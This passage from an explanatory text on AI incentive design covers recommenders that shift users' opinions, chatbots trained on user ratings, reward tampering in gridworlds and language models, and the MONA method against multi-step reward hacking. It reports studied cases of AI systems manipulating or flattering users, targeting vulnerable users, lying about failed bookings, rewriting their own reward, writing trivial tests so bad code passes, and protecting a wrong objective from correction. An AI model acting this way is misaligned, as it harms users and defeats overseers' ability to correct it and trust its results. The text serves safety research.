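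The repair works only if the model predicts what the user would click with their original opinions. Suppose the designers train it on records of people who had already spent weeks reading outrage posts. The model will predict 50 clicks for such posts, and the system will choose the outrage feed again. The diagram still has no path through this user's influenced opinions, but the prediction already includes the effect of changing them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

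Regular retraining can also reopen the path. If the designers refit the model every month to the latest clicks, this month's posts change the user, whose clicks then alter the model that sets next month's reward. A system that plans over several months could then earn more reward by changing the user. But if the designers never retrain the model, it won't reflect changes in taste that the system didn't cause.

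### Scoring an action as if opinions had taken their natural course

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this fix. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy for a purposeful agent to harm. Political beliefs are a likely example, since designers may have no ethical ranking of them, or no right to impose one. A market price can also be delicate, because deliberately moving it may count as illegal market manipulation.

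A *path-specific objective* counts only those effects of an action that reach the reward without passing through the delicate variable. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a default action, such as showing posts at random.
2. Work out how the delicate variable would develop after the default action. This is its natural course.
3. For each action the agent considers, calculate the utility with the delicate variable on its natural course and everything else responding to the action.

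In symbols, if Z is the delicate variable, a the action and ā the default, the agent maximises the expected value of

U(a, Z_ā).

The objective here is the same kind of nested counterfactual that defines the control incentive. With the varied feed as the default, the outrage feed scores 20.

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate the natural course. The most principled is to simulate what would happen under a trusted policy. If that is too hard, designers can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or hold it at its present value, as Everitt and colleagues do in their frozen model. The estimate must never depend on the agent's current action, even indirectly, because that would restore the incentive.

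The method requires a correct causal graph and at least partial observation of the delicate variable, and beliefs are difficult to observe. Somebody also has to decide what counts as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a complicated ethical decision.

A further problem arises when the agent's actions have effects over several steps. Suppose today's posts affect whether a user returns tomorrow, and returning affects both tomorrow's clicks and the user's later opinions. To evaluate the objective, designers must calculate the clicks based on whether the user would return after the actual posts, but the opinions based on whether the same user would return after the default posts. No experiment can put one person in both situations, so experiments alone cannot identify the objective beyond a single step. Designers can calculate it in a simulator, or estimate it under extra assumptions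 about how the two situations are related.

### Experiments with path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the idea on an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person stayed in the way, in which case the short route earns nothing, so it takes the long route and earns 1.

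If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short route. When Farquhar and colleagues made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took that route. Its average reward rose to 1.43, but its score fell to 0.9 once they subtracted 11 points for each push.

Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment simulated a recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users became more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate, but not their loyalty, because they thought a recommender may fairly earn loyalty with good service. They trained a population of recommenders by gradient descent and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. They used the path-specific objective in the score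 that decided which recommenders to copy.

All three estimates of the natural course slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Loyalty still changed about as fast as before. An older method, which moves each recommender to a different group of users at every step, looked better at first but ended with more drift. This happened because the method made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often.

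### Having no incentive to change the user

Even random recommendations caused some drift in that simulation. A path-specific objective removes the agent's incentive to change the user, but the agent may still change the user as a side effect.

Suppose the designers add a partisan feed to the example. The user already leans that way, so the feed would get 35 clicks even if the user's opinions stayed the same, but it also makes the user more extreme. The path-specific objective counts only the clicks the user would make with their original opinions, so the system picks the partisan feed over the varied feed, which scores 30. This radicalises the user, although the change in opinions adds nothing to the system's score. By the definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, the system does not intend the change, but the user ends up just as extreme as if it did.

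Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate variable *stable* if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed the right way in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Path-specific objectives are safe only when the delicate variable is stable. Stability is hard to prove, though a single harmful example is enough to disprove it.

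A designer might instead penalise any change in the user's opinions. In the diagram, this adds a path from posts through influenced opinions to the penalty, so the system again has a control incentive on opinions, this time to keep them fixed. It could avoid the penalty by hiding a news story that would have changed the user's mind.

### A simulation of induced preference shifts

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted designers to estimate, before deploying a recommender, how it would change its users. They simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that are easier to satisfy. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, so that a recommender could gain by moving users towards those preferences.

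The experiment compared a myopic recommender, which maximises immediate engagement, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over a longer period. Besides engagement, it measured how well the chosen items matched the preferences users had at the start, and how well they matched the preferences users would have developed with random recommendations, which stood in for natural change. A third recommender used reinforcement learning to maximise the sum of all three measures.

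| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the added measures | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement and drove users towards one small region of preferences. The myopic one did the same to a lesser degree, so short-term optimisation reduced the problem without removing it. The third recommender did well on the added measures, which is unsurprising because Carroll and colleagues trained it on them. They call its loss of engagement slight, but it got about 30% less engagement than the unrestricted long-term recommender.

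A real company cannot see its users' preferences. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model on simulated records of what users saw and chose, and used it to train and evaluate recommenders. The model ranked the recommenders in the right order but overestimated the value of the harmful ones. It estimated a total value of 7.17 for a long-term recommender trained inside the model without the added measures, when the true total was 3.36.

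### What is known about deployed recommenders

Evidence about real recommenders is weaker. Carroll and colleagues cite experiments in which changing the displayed content affected people's behaviour, moods and beliefs, but they wrote in 2022 that the degree to which recommenders manipulate preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". YouTube, Meta and others had already achieved significant gains by using reinforcement learning in real recommenders. Those gains could have come from matching content to users better, from changing the users, or both.

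These explanations are hard to distinguish using company records. The records contain clicks but not the preferences behind them. They also come from the recommenders the company ran, so they do not show what the same people would have come to like with a different one.

Researchers also make different assumptions about how easily opinions change. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be relatively stable, because most people can think for themselves while being influenced from many directions. Carroll and colleagues simulate users who move towards whatever preferences are convenient. A simulation can therefore show that a recommender would exploit malleable users, but not how malleable real users are.

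### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

A chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has a similar diagram. An answer can earn a thumbs-up because it is good, or because it has changed what the user believes or does. The chatbot's answers can influence its raters because the raters are its users, whereas a finished reward model was trained on ratings from people the chatbot cannot influence.

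Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small open chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from simulated users. They repeatedly collected conversations, labelled the especially well-rated and badly rated ones, and trained the model to produce more of the first and fewer of the second. The starting model had safety training and behaved well in almost all the settings, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

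- **Therapy.** Users wanted support for a harmful habit, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- **Bookings.** A booking tool failed where the user could not see it. The chatbot learned to claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, and gave better ratings later if they did. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** The chatbot learned to agree strongly with the user's views, however extreme.

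In the booking and advice settings, the chatbot gained by changing what users believed or did. In the politics setting, it only had to detect an existing opinion and praise it. This is *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them when they are wrong. A repair that bases the reward on how the original user would rate each answer would remove the gain from changing users' opinions, but it would still reward sycophancy, because the original user already likes to hear agreement.

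Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users vulnerable. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To see why a small minority is enough, suppose 98 of 100 users reward only sound advice and 2 reward only encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 thumbs-up, giving everyone encouragement earns 2, and giving each group what it rewards earns 100. The targeted policy is best however small the minority is, although it is hard to detect from the average rating.

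Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after this training. Mixing in safety data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Using a second model to filter out harmful conversations helped more. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and started steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

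The study's main weakness is that Williams and colleagues simulated users with language models prompted to give exploitable ratings. They argue that the results matter if even a small share of real users rate answers this way.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, provided evidence from real users. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

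The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Before the release, a small group of users tried the model and responded positively. But that trial also used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures, so it shared a flaw with the training. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because the users had responded well.

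This is good evidence that a developer can optimise for approval, see approval rise and still get a model it does not want. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI describes its account as an early assessment. It also does not show that the model had learned to change users' opinions, since flattery could have earned the ratings without changing anyone's opinion.

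### Measurements from 2026

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that real users gave thumbs-up ratings more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This comparison does not show that the harmful parts led to the thumbs-up ratings, because users rated whole conversations and there was no record of how the same users would have rated a better answer.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing chat models for a live product, reports that predicted thumbs-up ratings correlated highly with scores from the developers' usual reward model. The developers still judged the predictions unsuitable for direct reinforcement learning, because the predictor had learned to score flattery highly. This happened because users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "thank you" are common. The developers now use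 the predictions only to help rank sampled answers, which optimises the proxy less strongly.

The evidence from preference comparisons is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, scored how much answers in three datasets agreed with the user. The preferred answer was more often the one that agreed more, but by only 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and much of that margin came from cases in which the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own questions, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which uses annotators from five countries.

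Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, question whether preferences are the main source of sycophancy. They tested three open models on three benchmarks after each stage of training. Before any preference training, when the models had learned only to predict text and imitate example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Preference training raised the score in 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. A model can therefore learn sycophancy by imitation, without any reward from the user.

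Yang and colleagues studied fixed sets of comparisons rather than ratings from live users, so their results do not contradict OpenAI's account. But the results mean that sycophancy in a finished chatbot does not by itself show that user feedback caused it.

Personal information about the user can also make a chatbot more likely to agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. The profiles were synthetic and the models received no further training, so the study shows how finished models respond to personal information, but not whether they had learned to exploit it for approval.

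## An agent that can alter its own reward function

A recommender can get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. An agent might also alter how its reward is computed. A reward function is usually a program, and an agent that can affect the computer running it may be able to raise its reward without doing what its designers wanted. *Reward tampering* means getting a high reward by altering the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information it receives.

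*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives real and imagined examples of reward tampering. A bug in some versions of a Super Mario game lets a player run arbitrary code while playing, and a capable agent might use it to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains, and they became so addicted that they forgot to eat and sleep. Tampering is different from exploiting a badly chosen reward, which leaves the reward process alone. A tutor could raise students' scores by altering the marking program, which would be tampering, or exploit the test by drilling past papers.

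### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues study tampering in a *gridworld*, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want it to bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. Two numbers, the *reward parameters*, determine what each object is worth:

reward = diamond parameter × diamonds in goal area + rock parameter × rocks in goal area.

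The *intended* parameters, θ*, are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The *implemented* parameters, θ_t, are the ones the program uses at step t. They start out wrong, so the agent earns reward for rocks instead of diamonds. A user stands on one square and corrects both parameters if the agent visits. Two other squares each hold one of the parameters, and the agent can switch a parameter between −1 and +1 by stepping on its square.

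If S_t is the state of the board at step t, there are two rewards:

- observed reward: R(S_t; θ_t)
- intended reward: R(S_t; θ*)

The agent's utility is the sum of the observed rewards, and the designer's utility, G, is the sum of the intended ones.

The designers expect the implemented parameters to become correct if the agent does not walk around the user or step on the parameter squares. Everitt and colleagues define tampering with the reward function as influencing it by breaking such a condition. By this definition, the agent is tampering if it avoids the user, even though the parameters stay the same, but not if it changes them by visiting the user.

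### How a standard agent earns the most reward

Two kinds of path lead from the agent's action to its later reward:

- action → state of the board → reward
- action → implemented parameters → reward

The designers intend only the first, because they care about where the diamonds are, not about the numbers in the program. A change to the parameters also carries over to later steps, so a single action can raise the reward for the rest of the episode. The diagram therefore allows an instrumental control incentive on the implemented parameters, but not on the intended parameters, because no arrow leads from the action to the intended ones. However, the agent would gain nothing by tampering if the program already gave the highest possible reward in every state.

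Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the board has one diamond and two rocks. To keep the sums simple, we count reward only after the agent has finished moving things. The step counts are invented.

| Plan | Steps to finish | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past the user, bring the diamond | 5 | 15 × 1 = 15 | 15 |
| Avoid the user, bring both rocks | 7 | 13 × 2 = 26 | −26 |
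| Avoid the user, switch the diamond parameter, bring everything | 9 | 11 × 3 = 33 | −11 |

A standard agent chooses the third plan. Everitt and colleagues likewise conclude that an optimal standard agent would set both parameters to +1 and then collect rocks and diamonds alike.

### Judging plans by today's reward function

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem, in 2007, while designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent predict which states each plan would lead to, then score all of them with the reward function it has now. At step k, in an episode that ends at step m, the agent's objective changes from

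R(S_{k+1}; θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; θ_m)

to

R(S_{k+1}; θ_k) + … + R(S_m; θ_k).

Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimisation*. The agent cannot influence θ_k, because its value is already set when the agent acts. If diamonds count −1 today, changing the parameter does not raise their value in today's calculation. The recommender that was rewarded for clicks predicted from a user's original opinions relied on the same idea. The agent needs a model that predicts future states. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) adds that the method is easiest to implement when the agent knows its reward parameters.

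However, the agent's reward parameters may change over time. An agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, receive a correction, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called *time-inconsistency* (TI). How the agent acts toward the user depends on whether its plans take TI into account.

### Protecting a wrong objective or accepting correction

A *TI-considering* agent predicts that its later actions will follow whatever parameters are then in force. This gives it a new reason to care about those parameters:

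action now → later parameters → later action → later state → reward by today's parameters.

The agent does best by its current reward function if its later actions also serve that function, so it has an incentive to preserve it. In the gridworld, it gathers rocks and avoids both the user and the parameter squares.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will control all its future actions and use them to pursue its current objective. The idea comes from Orseau and Armstrong's (2016) work on agents that people can safely interrupt. In the diagram of this agent's objective, no path leads from the later parameters to the reward, so the agent has no incentive to change or protect them. In the gridworld, the user stands beside the starting square, on the direct route. The agent walks past, receives the correct parameters and gathers diamonds.

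With the invented numbers from before, the two agents value the routes as follows:

| Route | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|
| Past the user | −15 | 30 |
| Around the user | 26 | 26 |

The TI-considering agent predicts that after meeting the user it will bring the diamond, which the current parameters score at −1 for each of 15 steps. The TI-ignoring agent wrongly assumes it will still bring both rocks, for 2 points at each of 15 steps, and this mistake benefits the designers.

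If the TI-considering agent switched the diamond parameter, it would then add a diamond to the rocks and get a reward of only 11 under the current parameters, so it leaves the parameter unchanged. But it ends with an intended reward of −26, compared with −11 for the standard agent, which does tamper. In this example, removing the incentive to rewrite the reward function makes the outcome worse for the designers because the function was wrong to begin with.

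The TI-ignoring agent accepts correction but does not look for it. If the user stood in a far corner, it would gather rocks for the whole episode. And if a parameter square lay on the direct route, it would step on that just as readily as it walks past the user. These consequences follow from its objective, which gives it no reason to seek or avoid any change to its parameters. (An agent that tries to learn the intended parameters has a reason to visit the user.)

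Everitt and colleagues suggest choosing between the two designs based on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The training method may already determine the design. Some versions of SARSA, an algorithm that learns from the actions an agent goes on to take, may be naturally TI-considering, while Q-learning, which learns from the best actions available, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

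### The assumptions behind the claims

The claim that a TI-considering agent will want only to preserve its reward function depends on three assumptions, any of which can fail. Each assumption corresponds to arrows missing from the diagram.

- The reward function must be *private*, which means that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if others can inspect it. An agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate.
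- The reward function must be *uninformative* about how the world will respond to actions. This fails if the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful. A TI-considering agent might then make the change to see the reaction.
- Rewards must be *state-based*, so that the reward for a step depends on the state at that step and not on which parameters are then in force. Suppose designers tried to discourage tampering with a bonus for every step on which the parameters stay the same. Both kinds of agent would then have a reason to avoid the user.

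The first two failures are examples from Everitt and colleagues, and the third is invented. The TI-ignoring agent needs only the private and state-based assumptions, because it plans as if its future decisions would not use the later parameters as information. Everitt and colleagues accept that the assumptions will often hold only partly, and advise designers to judge each case separately.

### When the reward function is a person's preferences

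An assistant that serves a person judges its actions by that person's preferences, which it may also change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines an assistant that scores everything by the person's initial preferences. Unlike an agent that uses current-reward-function optimisation, this assistant never updates its standard.

In one example, Bob begins as a conspiracy theorist who wants conspiracy content. The assistant's best policy is to keep showing it to him and, if he loses interest, to revive his interest against his new wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Retraining the assistant on Bob's latest preferences may not help, because he may repeat the preference the assistant has maintained.

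Scoring an assistant by a person's initial preferences can also push the person away from those preferences. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike it if he became one. An assistant scored by his initial preferences should encourage him to become a poet and keep him in that life, although he would then rate it at −10 per step.

The change in Derek's preferences is a side effect, like the partisan feed's effect on its reader, so the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on his preferences. Carroll and colleagues still count this as an incentive, because every optimal policy makes his preferences develop differently than they would if the assistant did nothing.

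### Tampering with the information the reward function receives

An unaltered reward function can still give the wrong reward if it receives false information. Everitt and colleagues call this *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function). In one of their hypothetical examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its satellite receiver that lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

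In their gridworld version, the agent and the reward function share a view of only four squares. By visiting special squares, the agent can add fake diamonds or rocks to this view. The fakes are like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and they move with the agent. A standard agent earns the most by filling all four visible squares with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area. The path is

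action → how the world appears → observation → reward.

Tampering means changing the relationship between the task and the observation beyond the range the designers intended. An agent that turns its head also changes what it sees, but the designers expect this, so it is not tampering.

If the agent and the reward function share a camera, the agent has some reason not to cover it, because it needs the camera to see. With separate cameras, the agent can tamper with the reward function's camera without losing its own view, so its net incentive to tamper is stronger.

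One remedy is a *history-based* reward, which depends on the whole record of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In the gridworld, this function would reward an agent that takes one step up, moves right and stops. But designers who could write such a function could usually program the behaviour directly. A history-based reward also cannot prevent the agent from tampering with the reward function, because the original function can no longer penalise the agent once it has been replaced.

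The other remedy, which Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012, is a *belief-based* reward. It depends on where the agent believes the diamonds are, not on what the camera shows. The agent starts with an accurate view and can later remove any fakes, so keeping track of the real diamonds helps a model predict what the agent will see. Adding a fake to the view does not make the agent believe that it has moved a real diamond.

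The reward function must also decode the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One predictive model may store this as (0.9, 0.1), and another as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models and the reward function stayed the same, the function would reward the opposite behaviour. A TI-considering agent may therefore protect its predictive model, even from improvements. A TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive if its reward function is fixed and its predictive model is private. It may still exploit the reward function by entering belief states that the function scores wrongly. And if the agent's observations never reveal progress on the task, there is no reason to expect its beliefs to represent that progress either.

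Everitt and colleagues recommend combining belief-based rewards with TI-ignoring optimisation, so that neither kind of tampering benefits the agent under their assumptions. They prefer this to isolating or encrypting the reward process, because a sufficiently capable agent may get around most defences. Their argument concerns the objectives of ideal agents, and they leave building and testing practical versions to later work. Even if the approach worked completely, it would not help designers choose the right reward function.

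### Language models that rewrote their reward

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, trained language models on a sequence of environments that began with flattery and became increasingly easy to exploit. According to Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, some of the models then directly rewrote their own reward function in environments they had not trained on, without having been trained to do so.

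The models tampered with their reward less than 1% of the time, but neither further training on behaviour that did not exploit the reward nor training them to be harmless eliminated the tampering. Uuk and colleagues caution that the study may not measure the right thing, cover it fully or apply outside the laboratory. They rate the evidence for reward hacking as "weakly plausible", a judgement of its quality and direction rather than an estimate of probability. Their main doubt is whether such behaviour would arise without the artificial sequence of training environments. The experiment shows that models can generalise from milder exploitation to tampering, but not how often ordinary training would cause this.

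*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) tests a single arrow more directly. *Wireheading* is another name for tampering with one's own reward. Models answered questions and then graded their own answers. In one condition the grade was the reward, and in the other it had no effect on the reward. The prompts were the same, so any extra grade inflation in the first condition must come from the link between grade and reward. When the grade was the reward, the reward soon rose almost to its maximum while accuracy stayed low. Grades were less inflated when they did not affect the reward. One would expect this from the diagram, but the experimenters gave the models control of the grade, so the models did not have to discover how to get it.

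### The gridworlds with language-model agents

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), Çağatan and Zhao adapted nine gridworlds from the 2017 collection *AI Safety Gridworlds* for agents that read the board as text. They tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one of which reasons at length before acting. They ran 100 episodes of up to 50 steps each, with five random seeds. For each environment they recorded the observed reward and, where it differed, a hidden reward for doing what the designers wanted.

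The nine environments did not include rocks and diamonds. The closest to tampering was a garden in which the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all appear watered.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 (instruct) | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 (thinking) | 7.8 | 3.8 |

The maximum is roughly 55 for observed reward and 15 for hidden reward. Three of the four models therefore benefited from false observations, but none came close to exploiting them fully.

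These gaps are weak evidence of deliberate tampering. The prompts gave the board, the agent's symbol and the available moves, but not the goal or the reward. A model could have reached the bucket while exploring, without any information that it would affect a score. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether withholding the goal explained poor results in a different environment, a boat race in which an agent can earn reward by moving back and forth instead of completing laps. When they told the instruct version of Qwen3 to complete laps, its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. The thinking version reached 48 without that instruction. Missing instructions therefore explain part of the instruct model's failure in the boat race, but they did not run this test on the tomato garden.

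In a gridworld with a square that may shut the agent down, the thinking version of Qwen3 earned a high hidden reward of 41 because it did not resist interruption. But its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the square for an object to collect. A designer who looked only at the score might have concluded that the model accepts correction, as a TI-ignoring agent would.

Çağatan and Zhao also used reinforcement learning to train smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four environments that included the boat race but not the tomato garden. Before training, the models did badly on both observed and hidden reward. After training on the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. In another environment, where a shortcut carries a penalty only if a supervisor is present, the largest model reached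 about 40 observed and 25 hidden. That gap between observed and hidden reward was narrower than for some of the smaller models, but Çağatan and Zhao had to stop training the largest model on these two environments before it had fully converged.

They attribute the failures to a lack of exploration. The models quickly found a behaviour that earned some reward and settled on it before trying the intended one. More detailed feedback on individual steps did not solve this, nor did prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves or a bonus for varied output.

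None of this training involved altering a reward function or its inputs, so it does not show whether reinforcement learning would teach these models to tamper. A model that settles on the first reward it finds might well miss a way to tamper that takes several unrewarded steps. Denison and colleagues' sequence of environments may have mattered because each stage rewarded behaviour that brought the models closer to the next.

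## A coding agent that writes the tests it is judged by

An agent can manipulate its reward function without hacking it if its job includes producing part of that function. Suppose a developer has no reliable way to check a program, and asks a coding agent to write both the program and its tests. The agent can raise its score by writing tests that almost any program would pass, as a tutor could if the district let her write the exam.

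In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained such an agent at Google DeepMind. They were studying *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval* (MONA), a training method that gives an action no credit for the rewards it makes possible later. Instead, an overseer judges in advance how useful the action will be.

### Hacks that need more than one step

A *step* is one action, after which the agent receives a reward or some response it can take into account. In *single-step reward hacking*, the agent gets a high reward for one undesired action. Sycophancy is an example, because one flattering answer can get a good rating.

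In *multi-step reward hacking*, the agent earns a high return through an undesired strategy with at least two steps that are each necessary for that return but not enough alone. An agent that writes easy tests and then a bad program that passes them is doing this. The easy tests earn little by themselves, and the bad program would fail thorough tests.

Farquhar and colleagues consider multi-step hacks more dangerous than single-step ones. There are far more sequences of actions than single actions, and an early action can weaken the checks on later ones. A long plan can also lead to situations that no human has seen before and that people judge poorly. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step hacks, even those the overseer could not recognise. Developers would still need other methods for single-step hacks.

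### Replacing future rewards with approval

Let r_i be the reward at step i, and T the last step. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the action that maximises

r_i + expected value of (γ r_{i+1} + γ² r_{i+2} + … + γ^{T−i} r_T),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. MONA maximises

r_i + A_i,

where A_i is the overseer's *approval*, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person or a model, and can ask the agent to explain itself or spend weeks researching the likely consequences. But approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in the blog post *MONA*, describe this as getting foresight from the reward instead of from optimisation.

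An invented example shows the difference. The total is the reward for the code plus one tenth of the rating for the tests. Farquhar and colleagues used the same weights.

| Tests | Rating of the tests | Reward for the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.69 |
| Trivial | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.97 |

With γ = 1, ordinary reinforcement learning favours trivial tests because they lead to a higher total reward. When MONA trains the agent to write tests, it compares only the ratings, so it favours thorough tests. When it trains the agent to write code, it uses only the reward for the code.

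### What each agent has an incentive to control

In the causal influence diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, the action a_i leads to state s_i, which leads to each later state in turn, up to s_T. Each state has an arrow to its own reward, which is drawn as a diamond. In the MONA diagram, the only diamonds are r_i and A_i, and both depend on s_i. The action still affects later states and rewards, but none of these has a path to a diamond.

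Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about the agent's instrumental control incentives (the variables it can gain by influencing) when it chooses a_i:

- Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has an incentive to control every state from s_i to s_T and every reward from r_i to r_T.
- Under MONA, it has an incentive to control s_i, r_i and A_i, but no later state or reward.

The proof applies the graphical test of Everitt and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the path a_i → s_i → … → s_j → r_j exists for every later step j. Under MONA, no such path goes beyond step i. A graph can only rule incentives out, so the theorem's claim that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states holds for any numerical values in the model. The other incentives are possible but not certain.

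For the agent that writes tests, the ordinary diagram has two paths:

- tests → rating of the tests
- tests → how easy they are to pass → reward for the code

The designer's utility, G, is how well the code solves the original problem. MONA removes the path that runs through how easy the tests are to pass. The agent may still write easy tests for another reason, such as because a rater likes them. Farquhar and colleagues note that the recommender rewarded for predicted clicks is a special case of MONA in which approval is the only reward.

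### The test-writing experiment

The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. Farquhar and colleagues started from a public collection of simple Python problems, removed ambiguous ones, and used a larger Gemini model to rewrite problems and add new ones. The final set had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, each with 10 to 20 reliable tests that the agent did not see.

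For each problem, the agent first wrote ten tests. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash rated them, giving each test 1 point if it was both valid and correct, 0.3 if it was only one of these, and 0 if it was neither. The rater's instructions did not include checking whether the tests covered the whole problem. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus 0.002 for every character of code.

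Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with both methods, using ten random seeds for each. The rewards were the same, and the only difference was that ordinary reinforcement learning also credited the tests with the reward for the code. The researchers did not add a separate approval signal because the rating of the tests already served that purpose.

The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned a higher measured reward than the one trained with MONA, but its programs were much worse and did badly on the held-out tests. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary reinforcement learning reinforced them.

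The agents' work shows how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote better code. For a program meant to capitalise the first and last letter of every word in a string, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences and single letters. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent often repeated one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested a list that was already in order, then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function.

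The length penalty probably encouraged this. Returning the list unchanged takes 8 fewer characters than sorting it, which reduces the penalty by 0.016 points. Since the rating of the tests had only a tenth of the weight, an ordinary agent could accept a rating up to 0.16 lower and still get a higher total score.

### The "bad programmer" prompt

Gemini was already good at such problems, so to leave room for training to improve it, Farquhar and colleagues told it that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. They say that without this prompt, ordinary reinforcement learning still teaches the hack and MONA still avoids it, but the MONA agent learns nothing new.

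The prompt therefore does not explain the hack, but it makes MONA's improvement in coding harder to interpret. Part of that improvement may come from learning to ignore an instruction to fail. Farquhar and colleagues also believe that the prompt subtly affected exploration, because earlier training had done less to shape how the model behaves when told to write bad code. The experiment is good evidence that MONA can remove a particular incentive, but weak evidence about how well it would train a coding agent for practical use.

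### Why the MONA agent wrote thorough tests

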